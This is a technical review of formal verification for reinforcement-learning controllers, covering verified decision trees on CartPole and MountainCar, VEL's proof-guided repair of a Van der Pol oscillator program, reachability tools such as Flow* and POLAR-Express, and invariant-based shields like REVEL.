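König and colleagues extracted 21 trees with VIPER and trained 32 controllers with SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly on reward instead of copying a network. From each group they picked three that averaged at least 490 of 500 points over 30 episodes. They then tried to prove that each of the six keeps the pole and the cart within their limits for 200 steps, less than half the length of the scored episodes.

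The verifier could not prove any of the six safe, and it verified one for only 27 steps. Ranking the six by score gave a different order from ranking them by the number of steps verified. All six passed for ten steps, the horizon of the 2018 proof.

König and colleagues also looked for real failures by simulation. They found some for two of the six, VIPER trees with depths of 3 and 10. For the tree of depth 10, they drew 100 million start states and 12 of them led to a failure before step 200. The chance that a test of 1,000 episodes includes at least one such start is

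1 − (1 − 12/100,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,300. Twelve is a small count, so the true figure could reasonably be anywhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 16,000. A tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure.

These failures also barely affect the average return. Each one reduces an episode's return by at most 500 points, so together they lower the average by at most 0.00006 points. More ordinary training would be unlikely to help either. König and colleagues trained their own SYMPOL trees for 50 million steps, which is enough for 100,000 full episodes. A finished controller that failed this rarely would have about a 1% chance of failing even once in that many episodes.

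None of the 21 VIPER trees passed verification for 200 steps, and simulation found real failures for 20 of them. This is unsurprising for most of the trees. Some had as few as two leaves, and 18 had averaged below 490 points, so ordinary testing had already shown that they sometimes fail. The tree of depth 10 is the important case because nothing in its score suggested that it could fail.

### Which reported violations are real

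König and colleagues report no real failure for the four other high-scoring controllers. These may be safe for 200 steps, or they may fail from start states even rarer than those from which the depth-10 tree fails. The more often the verifier reports violations that don't exist, the less reason there is to suspect an unproved controller. König and colleagues ran three checks that bear on how often this happens.

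The first check measured the error in a single step. They took 18,581 boxes from CartPole verifications, moved each one forward a step, and compared the result with the smallest box that contains all the states actually reached. In the median case, the verifier's box was at most 0.02% too wide in any dimension. That is very accurate, but it measures only part of the error, because comparing two boxes cannot detect empty space inside both. In the worked step above, both new boxes are as tight as possible, yet more than half of the sliver that needs a different action is empty.

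The second check does detect spurious violations. For 18 CartPole controllers, it split the part of the start set that led to the first reported violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box passed the step at which the violation had appeared. Since the verifier is sound, no real run from that part of the start set fails at that step, so those 16 violations were spurious. The controllers might still fail at a later step.

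A verified depth of 27 steps therefore means that the proof extends no further than step 27, and it may be a poor guide to when the pole falls, if it ever does. König and colleagues' second check shows that spurious counterexamples do occur for CartPole. This rules out one of the two possibilities they suggest in their main text, that such counterexamples do not occur, and leaves the other, that they have too little effect to impair retraining. Finer boxes would give deeper proofs, but halving every side of a four-dimensional box makes 16 boxes, and halving them again makes 256.

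On MountainCar, nearly all the reported violations were real. The car has to reach the top of the hill within 200 steps, and the verifier checks narrow strips of start positions separately. König and colleagues tested six controllers on 1,024 strips each. For 2,737 strips, the verifier failed to prove that the car always reaches the goal in time, and simulation found a run that missed the goal in 2,698 of them, or 98.6%. At most 18 of any one controller's strips could be spurious violations.

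The same software's negative verdicts can therefore differ widely in reliability, even between two small problems. An unproved MountainCar strip almost certainly contains a failure, while a CartPole violation at a given step is more likely than not to disappear on closer inspection.

### Retraining from the states that led to trouble

König and colleagues built the verifier mainly to improve controllers. When verification fails, the verifier returns the boxes that overlapped the unsafe region, which can supply the rare failing states that ordinary training almost never reaches.

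Starting new episodes in those boxes would be useless, since the pole has already passed its limit there. So the method records the actions that led to each box and works backwards through them. On CartPole it goes back ten steps, or a fifth of a second. A steady push over that time can change the pole's angular velocity by nearly 3 radians per second, so a better controller often still has time to keep the pole within its limit. On MountainCar the method goes back all 200 steps to the start, because a car that misses the goal may have gone wrong at any point.

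Training then resumes from the existing tree. Half the episodes begin in the traced-back regions and half at ordinary start states, so that training doesn't undo what the tree already does well. After each round of 100,000 steps, the verifier checks the new tree, which replaces the old one only if the verifier can prove at least as many steps on CartPole or a larger share of the start positions on MountainCar. Training runs for up to 11 rounds on CartPole and 5 on MountainCar.

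For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop but began every episode at an ordinary start state. They still used the verifier to accept or reject each new tree, so the comparison isolates the effect of the start states.

| | With counterexample starts | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean verified steps before retraining | 63.8 | 63.8 |
| CartPole: after 2 rounds | at least 85.1 | at least 74.5 |
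| CartPole: after the last round | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: mean return, before and after | 496, 423 | 496, 477 |
| MountainCar: runs proved after 1 round | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| MountainCar: runs proved after 5 rounds | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: mean return, before and after | 84, 92 | 84, 92 |

The MountainCar result is more complete. None of the original controllers was safe, and on average the verifier could prove only 55.7% of start positions safe. After retraining, most runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal from every allowed start position.

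But most of that success did not depend on the counterexamples. In 42 of the 60 pairs of runs, both versions reached a proof, in an average of 2.2 rounds with counterexamples and 2.7 without. Only the version with counterexamples succeeded in 11 pairs, and only the version without them in 4. If the two versions were equally good and the pairs were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The pairs weren't fully independent, since all 60 started from six distinct controllers.

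On CartPole, the counterexamples clearly helped early on. After three rounds, the version that used them was ahead in 26 of 48 pairs and behind in 5. Later rounds are harder to compare because the verifier often ran out of memory, ending 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without. The final averages are therefore lower bounds, and the true gap could be wider than the 7.5 steps in the table. If the averages are taken at face value, about three quarters of the improvement came from further training combined with using the verifier to choose which trees to keep.

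No CartPole controller was verified for all 200 steps. König and colleagues attribute this to memory rather than the retraining. They may be right, but the verifier never finished checking these controllers, so they could also have real failures at later steps.

The deeper CartPole proofs also came with worse performance. An average return of 423 is 77 points short of the maximum, and an episode can lose at most 500, so at least 15% of the test episodes must have ended in failure. The median controller still scored 492, so a minority of the controllers accounted for most of the lost return. König and colleagues think this probably happened because retraining episodes stop at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. A controller could then learn habits that cause failure only after step 200, such as letting the cart drift slowly to one side.

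A controller could also gain verified steps by becoming easier to verify, without becoming safer. If a tree's boxes straddle fewer thresholds, the verifier has fewer chances to follow impossible states. Some of the gain may have come this way, since 16 of the 21 first violations were spurious.

For CartPole, König and colleagues kept only the controllers whose first verification reported a violation before memory ran out. This excluded 13 of the controllers they had trained, so the starting average of 63.8 steps comes from a selected group. Controllers picked for a poor first result would also tend to look better after any retraining, so the comparison with the second loop is more informative than the improvement from 63.8.

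Retraining doesn't guarantee that the new tree acts differently in the states that caused trouble. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning* (Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that does guarantee this. Its controllers are groups of trees whose leaves hold scores for each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. The method searches simulated failures for the decision that took the system from a state where safety was still possible to one where it was not. A solver then finds the smallest change to the leaf scores that makes the controller choose differently in every state where such a decision has been found so far.

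The changes are small, so the controllers mostly keep their skill. Across 13 kinds of planning problem, with very few exceptions, the repaired controllers were unsafe from a smaller share of start states and reached the goal at least as often as before. The final verification often ran out of time, but it sometimes proved the repaired controller safe.

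## An oscillator controller that passes every test but cannot be proved correct

König and colleagues used their verifier to choose start states and to accept or reject new trees, but still trained on reward in between. Wang and Zhu drop reward at this stage. Their method, VEL ("verification-based learning"), measures how far the sets computed by the verifier violate the specification, then adjusts the program's numbers to reduce that measure to zero. A workshop version, *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*, calls the method Marvel.

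Their running example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system in control theory with a position x1 and a velocity x2:

rate of change of x1 = x2

rate of change of x2 = (1 − x1²)·x2 − x1 + u

The term −x1 acts like a spring. The term (1 − x1²)·x2 feeds small swings and damps large ones, so without control the oscillator keeps swinging. The controller sets the push u every 0.05 s for 120 steps, or six seconds. Every run from the start box must end in the goal box without entering the unsafe one:

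| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.51 to −0.49 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Goal | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Unsafe | −0.30 to −0.25 | 0.20 to 0.35 |

Qiu and Zhu's reward-based search produced this program:

```
if 28.33·x1 + 4.23·x2 + 4.16 ≥ 0
then 6.79·x1 − 8.56·x2 + 0.35
else 11.01·x1 − 13.50·x2 + 8.71
```

At (−0.5, 0.5), the centre of the start box, the test has the value −7.89, so the "else" law applies and the action is −5.51 − 6.75 + 8.71 = −3.55. This strong braking cuts the velocity from 0.5 to about 0.36 in the first step. The velocity then climbs back to a little over 0.4, which carries the oscillator above the unsafe box. According to Wang and Zhu, the "then" law takes over from there and brings the oscillator to the goal.

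They report that the program reached the goal in extensive simulated tests. They then analysed it with Flow\*, an established tool for computing reachable sets. The computed sets kept growing, and the last one extended outside the goal box, so the analysis did not prove the program correct.

### What a failed proof can mean

Wang and Zhu point to a third possible cause of a failed proof, besides real failures and spurious counterexamples. Between two control steps, the system passes through real states that training never samples but that Flow\* includes, because it covers the whole 0.05 s.

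When x2 is a little over 0.4, x1 moves about 0.02 per step. The unsafe box is 0.05 wide, so a run at that speed could pass through a corner of the box between two readings, though it could not cross the full width. The reward would not penalise such a run, but Flow\* would be right not to certify a controller that allows it.

More training on real runs cannot fix spurious counterexamples or failures between steps, because the learner never encounters the states that cause them. Retraining from troublesome start states helps only if a real run from there visibly goes wrong. Wang and Zhu therefore work with the sets that the verifier computes, which they call the proof space.

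### Carrying a set of states through 120 steps

Flow\* describes each set with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval called the remainder. The polynomial approximates the state reached from each start state, and the remainder bounds the error. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which presents a verifier for neural controllers, defines a polynomial p and an interval I as a Taylor model of a function f if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the given range.

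The oscillator's first action shows why this is better than storing ranges. Write the start box as

x1 = −0.5 + 0.01·a and x2 = 0.5 + 0.01·b, with a and b between −1 and 1

Substituting these into the "else" law gives

u = −3.545 + 0.110·a − 0.135·b

The action ranges from −3.79 to −3.30, and the formula also shows that a higher starting velocity brings stronger braking. If the rates of change stay constant for one step, the width of the range of x2 shrinks from 0.020 to 0.018. A verifier that stored only the ranges would have to allow for the highest starting velocity occurring with the weakest braking, and the width of its range for x2 would grow to about 0.046.

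In each control step, VEL's verifier does the following:

1. It takes the Taylor model of the states at the start of the step.
2. It passes this model through the program to get a Taylor model of the actions.
3. Flow\* solves the differential equation for all of those states and actions at once. The result covers every moment of the 0.05 s, and its end point starts the next step.

The remainder is the weak part because it is an upright box, which usually has to grow when the system turns or shears it. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. For example, if a square of side 1 turns by 45° at each step, it stands on a corner after the first turn, and the smallest upright box around it has a side of √2, about 1.41. A verifier that stores only this box then turns the larger square and boxes it again, so the side grows by a factor of √2 with every turn. After ten turns, the box is 32 times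 as wide as the true square, which has not changed size.

One remedy is to combine the turns before drawing the box. Ten turns of 45° make 450°, which is the same as a quarter turn, and a square after a quarter turn fits an upright box exactly. *POLAR-Express* applies this idea within a neural network. It stores each remainder with the linear maps still to be applied to it, and boxes it only at the end. The drawback is that computing time grows with the square of the number of layers.

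The polynomial part of a Taylor model is not affected by wrapping, so the model's sets grow far more slowly than the squares. But the errors still compound, and a remainder that grew by 5% per step would be about 350 times larger after 120 steps.

The program's test also adds error, because VEL verifies the smoothed program. The verifier therefore has to enclose a sigmoid, and a steep sigmoid is hard to approximate with a polynomial. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows that once the test value can vary by more than π on either side of the switching point, adding terms to a Taylor polynomial centred there makes it less accurate. Over a range of ±4, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 is wrong by as much as 3.46, although the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which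 spreads its accuracy over the whole range, is wrong by at most 0.00044.

The oscillator's test multiplies x1 by 28.33 and x2 by 4.23, so near the switching line it reaches the limit of π when a set extends about 0.1 either side of its centre in both variables. The start box extends only 0.01, so the limit matters only after the sets have grown. A steeper test would reach the limit with smaller sets, so training a program to switch more decisively can also make its smoothed form harder to verify.

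Xie and Alanwar built two verifiers that differ only in whether they use Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials. On two simulated systems, one of them with a sigmoid that blends two levels of damping, the Taylor version's proof failed at step 17 or 21 of 100, while the Chebyshev version finished and proved the specification. The gain was usually smaller. On most of the systems where the choice of polynomial mattered, the Chebyshev version could handle a set of starting states 7 to 22% wider, and 67% wider for one neural controller. The proofs cover only a step-by-step model, so including the states between steps would require an extra enclosure.

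### The proof is about the smoothed program

A proof from VEL applies to the blended formula, not to the printed if-then-else. At the origin, the oscillator program's test has the value 4.16, which gives the "then" law 98.5% of the weight. The "else" law has the other 1.5%, but its constant is 8.71, so the blend outputs about 0.48, while the if-then-else outputs 0.35. The gap is usually much larger on the line where the test is zero, because the blend averages the two laws and the if-then-else uses only one.

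A proof of one version therefore does not carry over to the other. An engineer can rely on a proof of the smoothed formula only if the machine runs that formula. Otherwise, the engineer has to verify the if-then-else itself by splitting each set at the test's boundary, as the decision-tree verifiers do.

The goal is so small that even a difference of 0.13 in the action can matter. The oscillator can rest only where x2 is zero and the push cancels the spring (u = x1). With the printed numbers, no such point exists inside the goal. If the oscillator is at rest anywhere in the goal, either version of the program pushes it to the right, and a run calculated from the printed smoothed program misses the goal. This contradicts the reported tests, so the paper is probably missing a minus sign.

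If the first coefficient of the "then" law were −6.79, the oscillator would come to rest at x1 = 0.045 under the if-then-else program and at about 0.049 under the smoothed one. Both points are inside the goal, whose edge is at 0.05, though the second is inside by only about 0.001. The smoothed program would pass every simulated test, but an over-approximation error of a few thousandths would be enough to prevent a proof. This reconstruction is a guess, but it fits what Wang and Zhu observed.

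### Turning the failed proof into something to minimise

VEL's repair needs a loss that measures how badly a proof failed. For a single inequality, such as x1 ≤ 0.05, a state's loss is the amount by which it exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. If several inequalities must all hold, the state's loss is the largest of the individual losses, and if any one is enough, it is the smallest. For a computed set of states, VEL draws an axis-aligned box around the set, finds each inequality's largest loss in that box, and combines these losses in the same way.

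For example, suppose the last computed set spans −0.02 to 0.09 in x1 and −0.06 to 0.03 in x2. The goal requires four inequalities:

| Requirement | Worst state in the box | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| x1 ≤ 0.05 | x1 = 0.09 | 0.04 |
| x1 ≥ −0.05 | x1 = −0.02 | 0 |
| x2 ≤ 0.05 | x2 = 0.03 | 0 |
| x2 ≥ −0.05 | x2 = −0.06 | 0.01 |

All four must hold, so the loss of this set is 0.04. Now suppose an earlier set spans −0.33 to −0.28 in x1 and 0.33 to 0.38 in x2, so it overlaps a corner of the unsafe box. A state is safe if it is left of, right of, below or above the unsafe box. The set misses these conditions by at most 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.02, respectively. Only one condition must hold, so the loss is the smallest of these, 0.02. The loss of the whole proof attempt is the largest loss at any step, here 0.04.

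A loss of zero proves the program correct, because every state in every box then meets the conditions. The boxes contain the computed sets, which contain every state that a real run can reach, including those between readings. A correct program can still have a positive loss if the boxes are too large.

Unlike an average return, this loss depends only on how far the failing runs stray, no matter how small a share of the start set fails.

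To reduce the loss, VEL needs to know how it changes with each parameter. Flow\* cannot supply that gradient, so VEL estimates it by experiment:

1. It draws a random direction ω, with one random number for each of the program's parameters. The oscillator program has nine.
2. It moves the parameters θ a small distance ν along ω and computes the loss with the verifier. Then it does the same in the opposite direction.
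3. It repeats this for N directions and averages the results:

gradient ≈ (1/N) · Σ [ L(θ + ν·ω) − L(θ − ν·ω) ] / ν · ω

4. It moves the parameters a short way against this estimate and tries the proof again.

Suppose that, for one direction and ν = 0.01, the loss is 0.046 on one side and 0.034 on the other. The difference divided by ν is 1.2, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the parameters move by 0.012·ω towards the side with the lower loss. (An exact slope would divide by 2ν, but the missing factor of two only changes the size of the step.)

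Wang and Zhu acknowledge that the loss may settle at a positive value instead of reaching zero, since verification is undecidable in general. The search can also get stuck where no small change reduces the loss. Because it keeps the program's architecture fixed, it will fail if no program with that architecture can be proved correct.

The update also ignores reward, so a repaired program could meet its specification and still waste energy or move less smoothly than the original. It may also lower the loss by making the system easier to enclose, for example by adding damping that draws neighbouring runs together. This is legitimate, because a loss of zero proves that the program meets its specification, regardless of which changes produced it.

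### Results on fourteen tasks

Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 tasks and ended with a proved program for every one. Seven programs passed verification as soon as reward-based training had finished. Six of those proofs took between 0.25 and 9 seconds. The seventh, for the underpowered car in the valley, took 233 seconds. Wang and Zhu had not optimised VEL for hybrid systems, which jump between modes, and they model the car as one. The other seven programs needed repair:

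| Task | Final proof | Repair and proof together |
|---|---|---|
| B1, a small two-variable system | 27.3 s | 86.6 s |
| B5, a small three-variable system | 0.64 s | 2.0 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 1.7 s | 25.7 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 5.6 s | 196 s |
| Quadrotor | 2.2 s | 16.5 s |
| Car with unicycle steering | 0.75 s | 16.5 s |
| TORA near its rest position | 0.86 s | 151 s |

In TORA, a rotating arm inside a cart has to steady the cart, which is attached to a spring. Wang and Zhu plot the loss for six of the repaired tasks, averaged over five random seeds, and it falls to zero in all six.

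Wang and Zhu also proved something beyond the original specification: every run of the repaired oscillator program that starts in the goal box is back there at the end of the horizon and never enters the unsafe box on the way. As with their pendulum, this extends the proof to unlimited time. The oscillator may still leave the goal box for a while between the end of one horizon and the end of the next.

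They attribute the seven initial failures to approximation error because the programs had done well in tests. But tests can miss rare failures, and some of the seven programs may have had real ones, as one of the CartPole trees did. The repair works on either kind of failure, and the final proofs hold whichever kind it was.

CartPole was among the tasks that VEL proved at once, in 9 seconds, although König and colleagues could not verify any of their high-scoring CartPole trees for 200 steps. The two studies use the same start ranges, but their horizons may differ and their controllers certainly do. Wang and Zhu's program changes its push gradually, so a Taylor model can track it without the splitting that a tree's thresholds require.

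Repairing the oscillator took about as long as 15 runs of its final proof. If each verifier run took about as long as that proof and they ran one after another, VEL needed only a few updates. The start box is also only 0.02 on each side, about a fifth of the goal's width. A larger box would make the first computed sets larger and the repair harder.

### Are programs still easier to verify than networks?

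Wang and Zhu also trained neural controllers for the 14 tasks and tried to verify them with ReachNN\* and Verisig, two tools made for verifying such controllers. At least one of the tools succeeded on ten tasks, and VEL verified its program faster on nine of those. The exception was the car in the valley, where Verisig took 52 seconds to verify the network and VEL took 233 to verify the program. Neither tool could verify the network for the oscillator, CartPole, the car with unicycle steering or the TORA task in the table above.

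They claim that verification inside a training loop is more practical for programs than for neural networks, because the loop has to verify repeatedly. They do not intend the table as a comparison of the tools. Checking a small network on the oscillator took over 100 seconds with either tool, so 15 checks would take at least 25 minutes, which is slow but possible. On another task, TORA, ReachNN\* ran for more than 13,000 seconds without a usable result, which is too long for any training loop.

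Even this claim depended on which neural verifier they chose. *POLAR* (2021) had already computed tighter sets than ReachNN\* on a range of tasks, by carrying polynomials through the network's layers so that the action remains linked to the start state. Its successor, *POLAR-Express*, came out in the same year as VEL and was often much faster than the tools that Wang and Zhu used. These are the tasks on which the two works' specifications match most closely:

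| Task | Program, VEL | Network, ReachNN\* | Network, Verisig | Network, POLAR-Express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 27.3 s | 69 s | 49 s | 1.1 s |
| B2 | 0.25 s | 32 s | no verdict | 0.75 s |
| TORA | 3.7 s | no verdict | 83 s | 0.75 s |
| Quadrotor | 2.2 s | not applicable | 697 s | 13.1 s |

The program is faster on two tasks and the network with POLAR-Express on the other two. The networks and settings differ between the two works, as do some details of the specifications, so only large differences mean much. (The first three POLAR-Express times are for a single processor thread.)

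On B1, POLAR-Express spent 1.0 second on the network and 0.09 seconds on the system's motion, so replacing the network with a program could save about a second at most. VEL's 27 seconds must come from its software, its settings or the particular program it learned, and not from verifying programs in general. On controllers this small, the choice of verifier matters more than the choice between a program and a network.

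Neural verification has continued to improve since then. *POLAR-Express* also tested Flow\* paired with α,β-CROWN, a leading network verifier, on 24 small networks. The pairing reached no verdict on 22 of them, while POLAR-Express proved 20 and refuted the other 4. α,β-CROWN's developers have since built CROWN-Reach, which computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output and combines them symbolically with Flow\*'s Taylor models, preserving the dependence of the action on the state. It also splits the set of starting states and verifies many pieces in parallel.

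CROWN-Reach was one of four tools that worked on 12 tasks in the 2026 round of an annual competition (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Some of the controllers were larger than those in 2023. The network for the car with unicycle steering has a hidden layer of 500 units, while Wang and Zhu's had three layers of 20. Sasaki and colleagues still consider the very large networks used in many real applications out of reach. The start sets also remain small. For the same car, the start positions span 0.05 in each direction and the start speeds span 0.01.

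Another approach shortens the stretch over which errors can build up. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute sets forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. For a 20-step TORA task, they compute 15 steps forwards and 5 backwards. The backward set must contain only states from which the controller is certain to reach the goal, so they under-approximate it, which leaves out some of those states. If the forward set fits inside the backward set where they meet, every run reaches the goal. They report that this outperforms forward analysis alone, but the backward steps take more computation, and they tested networks with at most twice as many neurons as the competition's.

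VEL is also no longer the only method that uses a verifier during training. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that α,β-CROWN's bounds are differentiable, so a learner can train a network by following their gradient directly. VEL has to estimate its gradient from random changes, each of which needs two verifier runs. α,β-CROWN can also process tens of thousands of pieces of the state space at once on a graphics processor.

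These advances could also help programs. α,β-CROWN accepts any function built from operations it supports, and a smoothed program consists only of sums, products and sigmoids. A fair comparison would use the same verifier, task and start set for both kinds of controller.

Programs should keep an advantage where a short program can do a job that would otherwise need a large network. The oscillator program has nine parameters and one sigmoid, compared with 501 parameters and 40 sigmoids in the hidden layers of the network Wang and Zhu used for the same task. Fewer parameters also make VEL's random gradient estimates less noisy. The advantage disappears if the program calls neural networks, as the Ant's maze program does.

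## Verified programs used as a backup for an unverified controller

VEL's finished program controls the system by itself, so it has to be both verifiable and good at the task. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) separates these requirements. An unverified neural network does nearly all the controlling, and a short program with a safety proof takes over when the network's next action might lead to an unsafe state. The program has to keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

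Their method builds this backup as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains the network in the usual way.
2. A search fits a simple program that imitates the network.
3. A solver looks for a proof that the program keeps the system safe forever. The method accepts the program only if the solver finds one.
4. If the proof covers only some of the start states, the method fits another program for the rest and joins the two with an if-then-else.

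### A region that the system never leaves

The solver looks for an inductive invariant, a region φ that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves while the program controls it. A run that starts inside the region stays safe however long it lasts. Flow\*, in contrast, pushes sets of states through the loop step by step.

Zhu and colleagues describe the region with a polynomial E, so that φ consists of all states s with E(s) ≤ 0. The polynomial has to meet three conditions:

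- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every start state s
- E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step

Here is an invented example. A quantity x grows by a fifth at each step unless the controller corrects it, so x′ = 1.2·x + u. It starts between −1 and 1, and it is unsafe at 2 or more in either direction. The program is u = −0.4·x, which gives x′ = 0.8·x. Try E(x) = x² − 2, whose region runs from about −1.41 to 1.41:

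- In every unsafe state x² is at least 4, so E is at least 2.
- In every start state x² is at most 1, so E is at most −1.
- In one step E changes by 0.64·x² − x² = −0.36·x², which is never positive.

All three conditions hold, so x stays safe forever. Each condition covers at most one step, so approximation errors can't build up over a run as they did for the oscillator.

The hard part is finding E. The user sets its maximum degree, usually 4, and the solver looks for its coefficients. To show that an expression is never negative, the solver tries to write it as a sum of squares. In the example, the third condition requires 0.36·x² ≥ 0, which holds because 0.36·x² = (0.6·x)². Solvers can search for such sums efficiently, but the search grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two variables and 4,845 for sixteen. If the solver finds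 nothing, the program may still be safe.

### Adding branches until every start state has a proof

The imitation step runs the program in simulation and scores each state it visits. The score is minus the distance between the program's action and the network's, or a large fixed penalty if the state is unsafe. The search then adjusts the program's numbers by trying random directions, as VEL later did. For a pendulum that starts within 20° of upright, it found this program:

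```
−12.05·angle − 5.87·angular velocity
```

Having a network to imitate helps even with programs this small. Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a linear program directly on reward, for a pendulum whose controller may push only with a force between −1 and 1. Neither policy gradients nor random search produced a safe program, but imitating a network quickly did.

Often no single linear law can be verified for the whole start set. The method then uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which alternates between proposing a program and looking for a case that the program doesn't handle. A counterexample here is a start state outside every invariant found so far, though a run from that state won't necessarily fail. The method picks one and tries to find a program and an invariant for the whole start set. If the solver finds no invariant, the method shrinks the set to a box around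 the chosen state and keeps halving the box until a proof succeeds. It adds the new program as a branch and repeats until the invariants together contain every start state.

One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, a damped spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its position x starts between −2.5 and 2.5 and its velocity y between −2 and 2, and both must stay between −5 and 5. The first program's invariant left out the start state (2.249, 2), so the method fitted a second program there. The result is

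```
if E1(x, y) ≤ 0 then 0.39·x − 1.41·y
else if E2(x, y) ≤ 0 then 0.88·x − 2.34·y
else abort
```

where E1 and E2 are polynomials of degree 4. The tests are the invariants themselves, so each law acts only where its proof applies, and a run from the start set never reaches the last line. The laws are easy to read, but the tests are not. E1 alone has twelve terms.

The method may never finish, because it can keep shrinking the boxes without finding a proof. However, it finished on all 15 systems Zhu and colleagues tried.

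### How the shield works

The program and its invariant together form a shield. At each step, the shield uses the model to predict where the network's action would take the system. If the predicted state lies inside φ, the network's action goes ahead; otherwise, the program acts. In both cases the next state is inside φ, so the same argument applies at the next step. This guarantee would hold even for an untrained network.

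In the example above, suppose x is 1.2. If the network chooses −0.1, the next state is 1.34, which is inside the region, so the action goes ahead. If it chooses +0.3, the next state is 1.74, which is outside, so the program acts instead and brings x down to 0.96.

That intervention was unnecessary, since 1.74 is safe and the program could have brought x back from there. The polynomial x² − 3.9 also meets all three conditions, and its larger region would have allowed the action. The choice of invariant therefore affects how often the shield intervenes. But this kind of shield enforces only safety. A network that held x at 1.2 forever would never trigger it, even if its task was to bring x to zero.

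### Results on fifteen systems

Zhu and colleagues simulated each system for 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, or five million decisions. On seven of the 15 systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight. "Steps to settle" is the average time the system took to reach a steady state.

| System (state variables) | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network, program alone |
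|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (2) | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2, 9.8 |
| Pendulum (2) | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44, 59 |
| CartPole (4) | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681, 1,913 |
| Self-driving car (4) | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146, 514 |
| Lane keeping (4) | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375, 644 |
| Platoon of 4 cars (8) | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6, 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars (16) | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39, 55 |
| Oscillator with filter (18) | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694, 1,135 |

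The shield prevented every failure. It overrode about 1.9% of the network's decisions on the filtered oscillator and less than 0.04% on each of the others. Interventions can far outnumber failures because one correction may not be enough. In the platoon of eight cars, the network often produced another unsafe action right after the program corrected it. On the oscillator, 26% of the interventions were unnecessary.

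The program alone always took longer to settle than the shielded network, which supports using it only as a backup. Zhu and colleagues don't give settling times for the network without its shield, so these results don't show how much the shield reduces performance. The reduction must be zero on the seven systems where the shield never intervened, and is probably small where it intervened a few times in a million decisions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the shield trades performance for safety on the oscillator.

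Higher-degree polynomials can describe larger regions but take longer to evaluate. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. With degree 2, the solver found no invariant within two hours.

A shield can also adapt an old network to new conditions. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter pendulum failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented these failures. It took under ten minutes to build, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes.

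### REVEL: a verified backup during training

Zhu and colleagues add the shield after training, so it does nothing to prevent accidents while the network is still learning. That is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, keep a verified program in force throughout training. Their method, REVEL, uses this controller:

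```
if every possible next state under f(s) lies in φ then f(s) else g(s)
```

Here f is the network, g is a program made of linear laws and linear tests, and φ is g's invariant. "Every possible" refers to the set of next states that a worst-case model gives instead of a single prediction.

REVEL starts from a safe program written by hand and then repeats a version of PROPEL's loop:

1. It trains a network to copy the current program.
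2. It improves the network on reward while the shield is active. The program and the invariant stay fixed, so the proof covers every version of the network.
3. It fits a new program to the improved controller. It splits one of the program's regions in two, fits a linear law to each half and keeps the change if the program now imitates the controller more closely. While it tunes a law, it keeps the numbers within a range for which the verifier has proved every possible law safe.

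The verifier only has to check programs, not neural networks. Anderson and colleagues report that leading tools could not verify any of their networks within half an hour, which would make it impractical to verify networks inside a training loop.

The REVEL experiments covered ten tasks, including an adaptive cruise control that must follow another car closely without hitting it. The comparison methods were DDPG, with a penalty for unsafe states in its reward, and CPO, which limits unsafe behavior on average. Each violated the safety requirement during training on eight of the tasks. On a noisy road with a speed limit, DDPG averaged 1,130 violations per training run and CPO 8,526.

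REVEL stayed safe with little loss of performance. It matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks, and it beat CPO on four and did slightly worse on two. On four tasks, it also beat a version of itself that never updated its first shield, two of them by a wide margin. In the cruise control task, the car with the fixed shield slowed down earliest, while REVEL's car closed the gap faster and still avoided a crash.

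The main drawback of REVEL was the computing time needed to build shields. It built five new ones in each run, which took between 74% and 97% of the total time on eight of the ten tasks. For a car on a noisy two-dimensional road, building the shields took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for updating the network.

The method's definition of safety covers runs of any length, but in these experiments Anderson and colleagues proved only that each task's controller cannot violate the requirement within a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. They also had to write each worst-case model by hand, using linear pieces to bound curved functions such as sines.

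### When nobody can find an invariant

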